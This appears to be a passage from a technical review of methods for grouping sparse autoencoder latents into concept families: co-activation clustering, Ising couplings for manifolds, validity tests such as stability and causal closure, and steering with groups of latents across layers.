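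Another hub, in Gemma-2-2B, fired on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. The latents around it distinguished "one of", "some of" and "all of", and their relative strengths distinguished the cases in between. The "some of" latent was stronger for "many of", and the "all of" latent for "almost all of". Recording only whether each latent fires is enough to find this group, but it discards the differences in strength that distinguish its members' meanings.

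In a third case, grouping by token-level co-activation left out a related latent. One group of Gemma latents fired on the words "two" to "ten" but not on "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect number words and found that a latent for "one" was closer to the probe's direction than the group's members were. It was left out because it rarely fired with them, which the researchers suggest may be due to absorption.

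As SAEs got wider, latents fired together less often and the groups shrank. Clarke and colleagues interpret this as a sign that latents in wider SAEs behave more independently. But latents would also fire together less often if general latents had split into specific ones, since specific latents, such as those for single days, rarely fire on the same token. Grouping latents that fire on the same token may therefore find the fewest groups of related latents in wide SAEs, where such groups are most needed.

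### Concepts that lie along a curve

Days of the week, years and temperatures have an order, and a model can represent that order as a curve in its activations. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activations from Llama-3.1-8B on sentences that differed mainly in one such value, for example "They are {age} years old." The days of the week formed a circle, temperatures a line and years a helix, while colours lay on a curved surface. The researchers call these shapes manifolds. When they moved an activation along one of them, the model's predictions changed smoothly, for example from colder to warmer descriptions of the weather.

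An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways:

- In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold. The same latents fire at every point, and their strengths give the position.
- In tiling, each latent covers only part of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call it shattering if the parts barely overlap, as when each day has its own latent.
- Dilution is a messier kind of tiling. Several latents fire at each point, their ranges overlap heavily, and the whole group is much larger than the manifold needs.

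Their definition limits the number of latents used for capture to the number of dimensions in the surrounding space. The limit for a circle is therefore two, but an ordinary SAE needs three latents to reach every point of a plane.

The three cases produce different patterns of co-activation. Captured latents fire together, while shattered ones do not. In dilution, latents that cover the same region fire together, but those for distant regions don't. A method that groups latents only by joint firing would therefore find the captured group and miss the shattered one.

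### Finding exclusive siblings with an Ising model

To use both patterns, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each latent has a state s_i, which is 1 when it fires and −1 when it is silent, and the probability of a whole pattern of firing is

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where the left-hand sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number h_i accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together once all the others are held fixed, and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

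With only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula:

J = ¼ ln [p(1,1) p(0,0) / (p(1,0) p(0,1))]

Here 1 again means firing and 0 means silent. Suppose two siblings each fire on 1% of tokens and fire together on one token in a million, when chance would predict one in 10,000. Their coupling is about −1.16, compared with zero for independent latents, but their normalised mutual information is only about 0.002. Mutual information is small because exclusion between rare latents is of little use for prediction, whereas the coupling reflects how much less often they fire together than chance would predict, here by a factor of a hundred.

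In a full dictionary, holding the other latents fixed also helps remove indirect links. Two latents may fire together only because both respond to the same topic. If other latents track that topic, the coupling between the two should be close to zero.

Fitting the model exactly would require summing over every possible pattern of firing, which is infeasible even for a few hundred latents. Instead, the researchers predict each latent's state from the states of the others and choose the couplings that make these predictions most accurate, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary couplings. They then group latents by the absolute size of their couplings, using Louvain, a predecessor of Leiden. To check the groups, they test whether each group's activations have the low-dimensional structure expected of a manifold.

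Once the groups are known, the signs of the couplings become useful again for classifying them. The average sign within a group is close to 1 for capture and close to −1 for shattering. A large group with an average nearer zero is diluted.

Strong exclusion between two latents doesn't prove that they belong to the same family, because latents for unrelated concepts, such as French poetry and Harry Potter, may also seldom fire together. Holding the other latents fixed corrects for this only to the extent that those latents represent the context that separates the two concepts.

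### Tests of the Ising method

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with known answers. They used six variants each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed each of the 48 shapes in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each sample was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these samples, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to fire at once.

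To measure capture, they picked a few latents whose directions best matched a shape and calculated how much of the shape's contribution those latents could reconstruct. The result was best when about four latents could fire at once. Even then, the latents can't have fully captured every shape, because four shapes with an average of 2.6 dimensions would need about ten active latents. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer could fire, and the shapes became diluted when many more could.

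The Ising couplings recovered the shapes most clearly when about 8 to 16 latents could fire at once. In that range, the couplings formed distinct blocks that matched the true shapes, and reconstructions from each group of latents had the right form. The blocks were faint when the limit was lower and broke into pieces when it was higher.

This shows that the method can work without labels when the data are sums of separate manifolds. The experiment doesn't test the harder problem of correlated concepts, because the researchers chose the four shapes in each sample at random. In real text, topics make some concepts appear together and keep others apart.

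They trained SAEs of five designs on Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. None captured the manifolds compactly. Adding more latents kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions each manifold occupied, which the researchers take as evidence of dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired every ten years, on the same final digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Such an SAE would represent 1987 by combining a latent for years ending in 7 with one for the 1980s, and neither latent would look like part of a curve on its own.

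The groups seem more stable than their members. Individual latents from different SAEs matched poorly, both in direction and in when they fired on ordinary text. The SAEs matched much more closely when the researchers compared only activations from a single manifold.

They also compared five ways of scoring pairs, using the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature). A good score should be high for pairs within a manifold and low for pairs that span two. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one latent fires given that the other does) separated the manifolds most clearly. Decoder cosine similarity and the correlation of activation strengths did not separate them.

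The test was small, with only nine latents, chosen with the help of labels. Grouping by decoder direction found days of the week in GPT-2 Small and Mistral-7B, as the previous section described, so its failure here may not be general. The test also gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional co-activation, which takes much less computation. For an SAE with 32,768 latents, the Ising model has about 537 million possible couplings, while conditional co-activation needs only activation counts.

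The Ising method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias when it was run without labels on one of the Llama SAEs. It also found a group the researchers hadn't been looking for, which tracked the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. These examples show that the method can suggest new families, but they don't show how many of its other groups would make sense.

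Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround and warn that latents of mixed selectivity, which respond to more than one value or concept, make it unreliable. For example, a latent that fires on both temperatures and ages would be coupled to both groups and might cause the algorithm to merge them. Dilution, which they found in the Llama SAEs, also makes grouping harder because its mixture of positive and negative couplings doesn't form clear groups.

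They would prefer SAEs that treat a manifold as a unit from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) does this with block-sparse featurizers, which activate whole groups of latents together, much as SASA does. But *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that training may not put a concept in one group even when the group has room for it. That paper uses labelled objects in images to guide the groups during training, which requires knowing some of the concepts in advance.

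## Checking that a family is real

Every clustering method in the last two sections requires researchers to choose a setting, such as a minimum cosine, a share of links to keep or a number of clusters. Researchers group latents partly because single latents depend too much on the dictionary, but changing the setting can also change the groups. Someone who picks the setting with the most appealing groups may only have replaced an arbitrary choice of dictionary with an arbitrary choice of setting. Most algorithms will also return groups from data that contain no families.

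Evidence that a family is real has to come from outside the clustering. A researcher can test whether the family still appears when the method changes (stability), whether a description of some members fits the others (coherence), whether removing the family harms the model in the way its description predicts (causal closure), and whether its members change the output in the same way (shared effect).

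### Stability

A family is stable if roughly the same latents stay together when the threshold, algorithm or text sample changes, and if a matching family appears in SAEs with other random seeds and widths.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* covers thresholds and algorithms. It studies a model that plans a car's path from a camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). The researchers linked latents whose firing correlated above a threshold and treated each connected component as a cluster:

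| Minimum correlation | Clusters | Latents in each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 238 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 64, 36, 34, 27 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 |

The four clusters found at a correlation threshold of 0.35 correspond to slow straight driving, slow left turns, fast straight driving and slow right turns. All four remained at a threshold of 0.40, where they kept between 67% and 85% of their latents. A second algorithm, which maximises modularity and needs no correlation threshold, gave 94.3% of latents the same label as the first.

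The clusters don't depend on one exact setting, although a loose enough threshold merges them. But both algorithms used the same correlations, so their agreement doesn't rule out a problem with the data. The researchers also trained only one SAE on this layer, with one width and one seed.

Stability also doesn't show that the model computed the concept rather than received it as input. The clusters predicted the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes, but the instruction is one of the model's inputs. In a separate experiment that recombined images, instructions and motion, the instruction alone accounted for 26% of the variation in the latents.

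Changing the seed is a harder test. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting points. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

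The latents that rarely reappeared still spanned much the same subspace in each SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 concepts, 20 of which shared a two-dimensional subspace. The SAEs partly recovered the shared subspace but divided it differently each time. Latents for those 20 concepts reappeared in about a quarter of the other SAEs, while latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly all of them.

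A family could therefore be stable even if none of its members is. Matching latents one by one would miss this, so a better test is to measure how much of each new decoder direction lies in the subspace spanned by the old family. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, a five-dimensional subspace would contain about 0.2% of a random direction's squared length. Even a modest overlap would be well above chance, though a dominant direction like the one Delisle and Tan describe could also produce it.

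The GPT-2 result supports small families only indirectly. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspace of all the unstable latents at once, which took up around 60% of the model's dimensions. A family of five latents might not reappear as reliably. Even a family that appears in every SAE could be an artefact, because the same training objective tends to produce the same absorption and hedging.

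### Coherence

Researchers usually score a latent's description by having a language model predict the latent's activations on other texts from the description (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*). The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

That score tests one latent on new texts. To test a family, a researcher should hold out some of its members as well. For example, a model could write a description from the latents for Monday to Thursday and use it to predict when the latents for Friday, Saturday and Sunday fire.

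The share of a latent's firing that the family's description covers is a fairer score than correlation. The description "days of the week" predicts firing on all seven days, but the Friday latent fires on only one of them, so the correlation would be low even though the description is right.

A vague description like "English prose" would also score well on coverage, so the family should pass only if its description covers the held-out members much better than it covers latents outside the family that fire about as often. Some of those outside latents should be closely related to the family, such as latents for months, because almost any description can exclude a latent for computer code.

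A family can pass this test without matching the concept a researcher wants, as the "side" cluster that Lim and colleagues found probably would.

A latent can get a high description score even when the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and some latents still got high scores, although few of them reappeared across seeds. Even an untrained model's activations depend on the input tokens, which may be enough to give a latent a describable pattern.

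Ronge and colleagues point out that these descriptions are based only on when a latent fires, not on how it influences the model, so they also require that changing the latent changes the corresponding concept in the output.

### Causal closure

To test causal closure, the researcher removes a whole family F while the model runs:

h' = h − Σ z_i d_i, summed over the latents i in F

This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The family passes if removing it causes the damage its description predicts, and causes more of that damage than removing comparable random groups does.

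*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) gives a full protocol for such a test. Xu studied attention heads, so the results are not evidence about families of latents. Xu clustered the heads with a version of the Ising method from the previous section, applied to how strongly each head focused on a single token.

Xu then switched off one cluster at a time and compared the damage with that from five random sets of the same number of heads. To pass, the removal had to increase the loss (the model's prediction error on the next token) and reduce both accuracy and the correct token's raw score. The damage also had to stand out from the random sets. The models were OLMo 1B, Pythia 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B:

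| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for random heads | Change in correct token's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo, ordinary | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia, ordinary | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, ordinary, where Xu found the cluster | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |
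| OLMoE, ordinary, other texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +0.24 |

The OLMo and Pythia clusters passed, though Xu calls the 25-head result weak. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. When Xu clustered its heads using all the ordinary texts together, the clusters were unrelated to known types of head. Xu then sorted the texts into four groups by which subnetworks processed them and clustered the heads separately for each group.

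In one group, the clusters agreed with the known types at 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten random divisions of the texts averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151, so the structure was probably not a statistical accident. Yet removing the chosen cluster improved the model's predictions, and did so more on texts outside the group. If the cluster's heads had helped the model predict texts in the group, removing them should have made predictions worse, especially on those texts.

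The failure is a little less clear than Xu suggests. On the texts where Xu found the cluster, the correct token's score fell, which counts as damage under the protocol, while accuracy barely changed.

Xu recommends the correct token's raw score as the main measure, but this can be misleading because the model's probabilities depend only on differences between scores. If every token's score falls by 3, the probabilities stay the same. For Pythia on ordinary text, the correct token's score fell by 3.00 while the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu attributes this to later layers making up for most of the missing heads. A general fall in scores could also produce these numbers, although accuracy fell too, from 27.9% to 21.1%. The gap between the correct token's score and those of its closest rivals would be a safer measure.

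Five random sets are also too few. If a cluster were no different from a random set, it would still do more damage than all five about one time in six. With 99 random sets, the chance would be 1%. The artificial texts are also a weak test because OLMo predicted only 1% of the answers correctly before Xu removed anything, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

#### Size and firing rate

Without random sets for comparison, almost any large enough group would look important. In Pythia, random sets of 25 heads from the same layers as the cluster raised the loss by 1.47, more than half of the cluster's 2.69.

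The self-driving clusters show the same problem in a test without removal. One measure checked whether the 50 scenes that most activated a cluster had the same route instruction. All four clusters at the 0.35 threshold scored 100%, but so did the single cluster at 0.20, so the measure couldn't distinguish a family from a cluster of 238 latents that included most of the dictionary.

The evidence that a family is real is stronger when removing a small group causes most of the damage. In the artificial test, removing the five OLMo heads did slightly more damage than removing all 16 heads in their layer.

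Random groups of latents need closer matching than random groups of heads, because most latents are inactive on any given text. Removing an inactive latent changes nothing, so removing a family that fires often would easily have a larger effect than removing a random group of the same size. The random groups should fire about as often and as strongly as the family.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used this kind of matching in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They gave Gemma-2-2B four tasks that depended on the prompt, such as copying a word that had followed an earlier phrase. For each task, they selected the latents that fired at the last token on at least 90% of examples. They then removed each set while the model ran on examples it had answered correctly, and compared the effect with that of removing 20 random sets matched for size, firing frequency and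 average strength.

In one task, the model had to spot certain words and give the label that the prompt assigned to them. Removing the nine selected latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the random sets left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected latents lowered accuracy more in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, but in the closest case accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the random sets.

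Groups of latents can therefore pass a well-matched closure test. But these groups came from labelled tasks, not from clustering, and their members nearly always fire on the same token. The results don't show whether a cluster whose members fire on different tokens would pass. A group can also pass when only some of its members matter, for example when two of its nine latents produce the whole effect.

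### Shared effect

Removing one family member at a time to find passengers can miss a latent's effect, because its siblings may sustain the behaviour without it. Suppose two siblings each add 3 units towards a behaviour that needs only 2. Removing either one leaves 3 units, so the behaviour continues and both latents look inert, but removing both stops it. A researcher can catch such cases by removing the whole family and then restoring one latent at a time. In this example, restoring either sibling brings the behaviour back.

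Firing patterns can't show which latents in a family affect the model's output and which only fire alongside those that do. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give the example of a model in which two quantities are always equal but only the second affects the output. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does nothing.

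They found a milder case in Gemma-2-9B, which gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had ranked latents by their association with the model's answers to this kind of question. Removing the top-ranked latent barely affected the probability, but removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that changed the activations only a quarter as much.

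Guo and colleagues instead estimate a latent's effect from the model's gradient:

α = average of Δ · ∇F over many prompts

Here Δ is the change that an intervention makes to the activations, and ∇F describes how the output responds to small changes in them. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for every latent. For removals that had any effect, the gradient on the same prompt correctly predicted in 91% to 97% of cases whether the answer would become more or less likely. A linear probe was right in 17% to 35% of cases, partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

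Guo and colleagues also removed sets of up to ten latents on new prompts. In every combination of model and task, the sets chosen by estimated effect changed the output more than those chosen by correlation. However, the gradient measures only the effect of small changes. It would be zero for both siblings in the example above, because slightly weakening either one leaves the behaviour intact.

It is also hard to say what counts as the same effect. With a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, Hoang and colleagues removed one latent in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. One of their measures is the average similarity between the changes in different contexts:

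C = average of cos(Δ_a, Δ_b) over all pairs of contexts a and b

where Δ_a is the list of score changes in context a. If C is close to 1, the latent pushes the output in the same direction every time. This was rare. Across three SAEs, they had enough data on 10,632 latents selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in. Only 25 of these had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. About 2,000 others had some simpler pattern, usually spread over several directions.

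This analysis compares one latent's effects across contexts and doesn't compare different members of a family. But if a single latent's effect varies this much, requiring all members to have identical effects would rule out nearly every family. Members of a real family should also differ somewhat. A Monday latent should favour "Monday" and a Tuesday latent "Tuesday", so comparing their effects on every token could make them look unrelated. A better test is to choose a measure of the whole concept in advance, such as the total probability of all the weekday names, and check that each member moves it in the same direction.

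Removing a latent has no effect on prompts where it doesn't fire, so siblings that never fire together are easier to compare by adding each one's decoder direction to the model's activations on the same prompts. Adding a latent's direction can have a strong effect even when removing the latent has none. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes SAE latents that matched features perfectly in direction and could steer them strongly, but couldn't detect them.

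Researchers can also compare effects between SAEs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent from a vision model and then, separately, removed its closest match by decoder direction in an SAE with another seed. If δ and δ' are the resulting changes in the output, the error is

ε = Σ‖δ' − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖², summed over a set of images

A pair passed if its ε was at most 0.25. Between 12% and 70% of the 2,560 pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. None passed when Li shuffled the matches.

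Li then replaced the single match with several latents from the second SAE. A weighted combination of all the second SAE's latents raised the number of passes from 304 to 345 in the worst setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best. These combinations should have helped much more if the second SAE had just split the first one's latents into pieces, so grouping latents doesn't necessarily remove the differences between dictionaries.

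Families might still carry over between SAEs better than single latents do, since Li replaced only single latents and compared only SAEs of the same width. A researcher could apply the same formula to a family and its rebuilt counterpart in another SAE. A version that needs less compute compares what the two add to the activations at the SAE's layer. For single latents, it disagreed with the full test on only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

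## Steering with a family

A researcher steers with a family by combining the decoder directions of several latents into a single change to the model's activations. Combining related latents can cancel much of the error in their individual directions, but including latents that don't belong in the family undoes this benefit. The gain has to be measured against steering with a single latent chosen for its effect on the output.

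### Combining the directions

The combined vector is a weighted sum over the latents in the family F:

v = Σ w_i d_i, summed over i in F

The researcher then adds λv to the activations, as with a single latent. The members can have equal weights, or each weight can be the latent's average activation on texts that show the concept, which keeps the members in the proportions in which they normally fire. A third option multiplies that average by the latent's cosine similarity to a member the researcher already trusts, so that doubtful members count for less.

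With examples of both wanted and unwanted behaviour, the researcher can also subtract latents that go with the unwanted kind:

v = Σ z̄_j d_j − Σ z̄_k d_k

The left-hand sum covers latents that fire more strongly on the wanted texts, and the right-hand sum covers those that fire more strongly on the unwanted texts. Each z̄ is a latent's average activation on the kind of text where it fires more strongly.

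A small example shows what combining can gain. Let c be the direction of the concept, with length 1, and suppose the family has four siblings:

d_i = 0.8c + 0.6u_i

Here u_i is the detail specific to sibling i. It has length 1 and is at right angles to c and to the other three details. Each sibling has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the concept. The four siblings add up to 3.2c plus 0.6 times the sum of the details. The concept parts add in full, but the detail parts are at right angles to one another, so their combined length is only 1.2. The sum has length √(3.2² + 1.2²) = 3.42, and its cosine similarity with the concept is 3.2/3.42, or 0.94.

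The raw sum is also 3.4 times as long as a single direction, so with the same λ the family would push 3.4 times as hard and could look more effective (or more damaging) for that reason alone. A fair comparison requires scaling both vectors to the same length, or testing each at a range of strengths and comparing the results at equal fluency. If both vectors move the activation 0.8 along the concept, the single latent also moves it 0.6 in an unrelated direction, compared with 0.3 for the family.

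Most of the benefit comes from the first few siblings. Two reach a similarity of 0.88, four reach 0.94, and ten reach 0.97. If one of the four has four times the weight of each of the others, the similarity falls to 0.91. Unrelated latents reduce it more. Adding four of them, at right angles to everything else, to four equally weighted siblings lowers the similarity to 0.81, about the same as for a single sibling.

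Averaging also can't remove an error that all the siblings share. Suppose each direction has a component of 0.4 along the same unwanted direction, and the rest of its detail is unique to it. The average of four siblings then reaches 0.87, and adding more siblings can't raise it above 0.89. Hedging or the dominant directions that Delisle and Tan found could cause a shared error like this.

The example assumes that the concept has a single direction. Adding the latents for all seven days would push the model towards days of the week in general, and much of what distinguishes Monday from Tuesday would cancel. The sum is therefore suited to turning a broad concept up or down, but not to making the model say "Monday".

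### Adding neighbours to a ranked selection

Many steering methods score every latent by how differently it behaves on wanted and unwanted texts, then combine the k latents with the highest scores. Liu and colleagues found that success rose quickly as k grew from 100, then levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 latents and drew 50 more at random from those ranked 50 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets beat the top 100. If a typical set was about as good as the top 100, a few would beat it by luck, so this mainly shows that the exact ranking matters little in that range.

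They then trained linear probes for the same tasks and compared each latent's direction with the probe's. Similarity fell off steeply with rank, but some low-ranked latents were still close to the probe. Liu and colleagues attribute these to feature splitting, and their method, Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (NIFS), tries to recover them:

1. Form a pool of the 2k highest-scoring latents.
2. Go down the ranking and add each latent to a core set, along with its β nearest neighbours in the pool by decoder cosine similarity.
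3. Stop when core latents and neighbours together number k.
4. Multiply each neighbour's usual weight, its average activation, by its highest cosine similarity to any core latent.

With k = 100 and β = 3, NIFS selects roughly 25 core latents and 75 neighbours. The total is still 100, so some places go to neighbours of the top latents instead of to the next latents in the ranking. NIFS can't find a sibling that ranks below 2k.

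The main tests used Gemma-2-2B, with an SAE of about 65,000 latents, and Llama-2-7B, with one of about 131,000. Both SAEs were at layer 14. There were three tasks:

- In knowledge conflicts, a passage contradicts what the model remembers, and the model should answer from the passage.
- In sentiment, the model should continue a film review positively. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations.
- In detoxification, the model should continue a prompt that tends to draw out toxic text without being toxic. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, judged the result.

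Liu and colleagues added NIFS to four existing scoring methods and ran each experiment with five random seeds. The table shows the gain in success rate, in percentage points. An asterisk marks p below 0.1, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05.

| Latents scored by | Llama, conflicts | Llama, sentiment | Llama, toxicity | Gemma, conflicts | Gemma, sentiment | Gemma, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
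| Mean activation | 0.08 | 3.02* | 4.50* | 1.19* | 0.61* | 0.02 |
| Firing frequency | 1.79* | 1.30* | 1.53* | 0.67 | 0.79* | 0.46* |
| Both of these | 1.19 | 2.15* | 2.21* | 1.13* | 0.57 | 0.70* |
| Mutual information | 1.63* | 1.31 | 1.28* | 0.30 | 1.99* | 4.21* |

All 24 differences favour NIFS and 17 have an asterisk, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the median gain is only about 1.2 points, while the choice of scoring method moved the sentiment score on Llama by 20 points. Fluency hardly changed. NIFS has an extra setting, β, which Liu and colleagues tuned on validation data for each task. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, NIFS helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, by at most 2.75 points.

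The largest gain, 4.50 points, comes from the least trustworthy combination of model, task and scoring method. With more latents, Llama produced meaningless text in this combination, and the toxicity scorer gave that text abnormally high success rates, so Liu and colleagues set k to 100. Fluency at that setting was close to that of the other methods, so the gain may be genuine, but damaged text could most easily be scored as harmless here.

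#### The controls

To find out whether similarity matters, Liu and colleagues compared NIFS with three simpler selections on detoxification with Gemma-2-2B. The figures are success rates:

| Selection | Mean activation | Firing frequency | Both of these | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIFS | 70.2 | 67.7 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| Original top k | 68.6 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 70.4 |
| Core latents only | 65.6 | 64.6 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
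| Core plus random latents from the pool | 67.0 | 65.6 | 64.1 | 69.1 |
| Ten times as many latents | 66.2 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 69.1 |

Similar neighbours beat random ones by 2 to 6 points, which is the paper's best evidence that grouping by direction has an effect. Adding many more latents made the results worse, as we would expect from the toy example if most of them are unrelated to the concept. However, Liu and colleagues don't say whether the steering vectors had equal length. Similar directions add up to a longer vector than random ones do, so some of the difference could come from stronger steering.

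The baselines in this table also differ from the main results, with the original methods scoring 0.9 to 6.4 points lower on the same model and task. With three of the four scoring methods, NIFS scores lower in this table than the original selection did in the main results. The two experiments must have differed in some way that affected the scores more than NIFS did.

A test of the reweighting step has a similar problem. It is labelled as detoxification on Gemma-2-2B, but its baseline scores are identical to those for knowledge conflicts on Llama-2-7B. If the results are for Llama, neighbours helped in all 12 comparisons even at full weight, and reweighting helped further in 10.

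Six of the ten neighbours that Liu and colleagues list for the detoxification task have a similarity below the paper's chance threshold of 0.24, although the average neighbour is above it. Of the four that pass, three have descriptions with no clear link to their core latent. One of these is a latent for punctuation, which has a similarity of 0.44 to a latent for medical test results.

This matters because the reweighting uses similarity to measure relevance. Going by the listed pairs, the punctuation latent keeps 44% of its weight, while a profanity latent, which clearly belongs in a toxicity family, keeps 24%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that NIFS depends on the quality of the original selection, since neighbours of an irrelevant latent are rarely useful.

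### Choosing the weights together

NIFS sets each neighbour's weight regardless of what the rest of the set already contributes. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) solves for all the weights together. Its method describes a set of texts by how often each latent fires on it, then searches for a steering adjustment that would bring the model's firing rates closer to those of a target set.

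For a small push, the remaining distance is approximately a quadratic function of the list of weights, w:

J(w) = t·w + ½ wᵀQw

Each entry of t describes how quickly a latent closes the gap, and the matrix Q describes how the latents' effects overlap. For a fixed set of latents, the best weights are −Q⁻¹t. The algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the latent that would reduce J most after the other weights are readjusted. It skips latents that would push the model too far from a reference set of texts.

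Because of the overlap term, a sibling that exactly duplicates a latent already in the set can't reduce J any further. NIFS would give that duplicate full weight, because its similarity to the core latent is 1.

Morise asked models to write a question about a topic and steered them towards one of seven types, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. In Gemma-2-9B, steering with 100 latents at layer 31 produced the intended type 95% of the time on average, compared with 88% for a method that scores latents one by one. Telling the model which type to write had a lower average, 82%, mainly because it worked only 26% of the time for questions about scope.

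These averages favour steering because, for each type, Morise reports the best result over 17 strengths and two settings of the limit on side effects, selected on the same 200 topics used for the final score. The prompt had no such settings to choose from. Prompting still did much better on some types. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting produced questions about causes 86% of the time, compared with 44% for the jointly weighted latents.

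A safety experiment suggests that the best set of latents for steering may not be a family. Morise chose latents to move a model from harmful towards harmless replies and inspected the ten most influential. Four responded to dangerous content or to phrases that signal compliance or refusal. The other six responded mostly to conversational phrases such as "Thank you for sharing". Grouping latents by shared meaning would probably have left these six out.

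### Groups that span layers

The families described so far belong to one SAE at one layer. But a model usually builds an answer over many layers, and related latents can appear in several of them.

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are the latents active on that prompt, and its links estimate how much each latent contributed to later latents and to the answer. The latents usually come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input itself. The graphs are hard to read one latent at a time, so in those Anthropic published in 2025, researchers manually grouped latents that seemed to play the same role into supernodes.

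For example, for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", one supernode groups the latents for Vermont, an intermediate step the model needs to reach "Montpelier". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a typical simplified graph as having 30 to 50 named supernodes.

*ADAG* (2026), one of several attempts to automate the grouping, compares latents by what activates them and by how they affect the output. Latents with similar causes often have opposite effects, so putting them in one supernode would weaken steering. The method therefore sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two scores. If two latents have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.5, their combined score is 0, whereas a plain average would be 0.2. The same check could help with ordinary families, since neither decoder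 similarity nor co-activation guarantees that two latents push the output the same way.

Many latents don't fit into any supernode, so a supernode diagram can leave them out. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automatic method grouped 60% of the transcoder latents in 100 graphs about state capitals, or about 27 of the 45 in each. Individual neurons are evidently harder to group than dictionary latents. The method grouped only 22% of the neurons, and the neuron version had no Vermont supernode.

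#### Replacing China with Nigeria

The most direct test of steering with groups across layers comes from Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They used SAEs with 16,384 latents at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and built the groups, which they call modules, from single prompts:

1. For each layer, keep the latents that are among the five most active on at least one token.
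2. Link two latents in adjacent layers if their activations correlate above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt.
3. Discard latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text.
4. Treat each connected component as a module.

The correlation threshold is less strict than it looks, because two latents that fire only on the same single token of a short prompt have a correlation of 1, whatever they represent. The main evidence for these modules is therefore the effect of switching them off.

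Usually only two or three modules per prompt had much effect. For a prompt about China's capital, the model normally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. When the researchers removed the China module, the most likely answers were other countries' capitals, led by Madrid. When they removed the module for capital cities, the most likely answers included "China" and "Shanghai".

Deng and colleagues then replaced one concept with another by removing the module for the concept in the prompt and amplifying the module for the new one. They raised each latent in the new module by a fraction of its highest observed activation. When they replaced China with Nigeria in a question about the language of China, the model answered "English", Nigeria's official language, with a probability of 71%. The next most likely answers were the beginnings of the names of other languages spoken in Nigeria. They could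 also replace the relation, for example turning a question about language into one about currency, or replace the concept and the relation at once.

The success rates varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translations of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transformations of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

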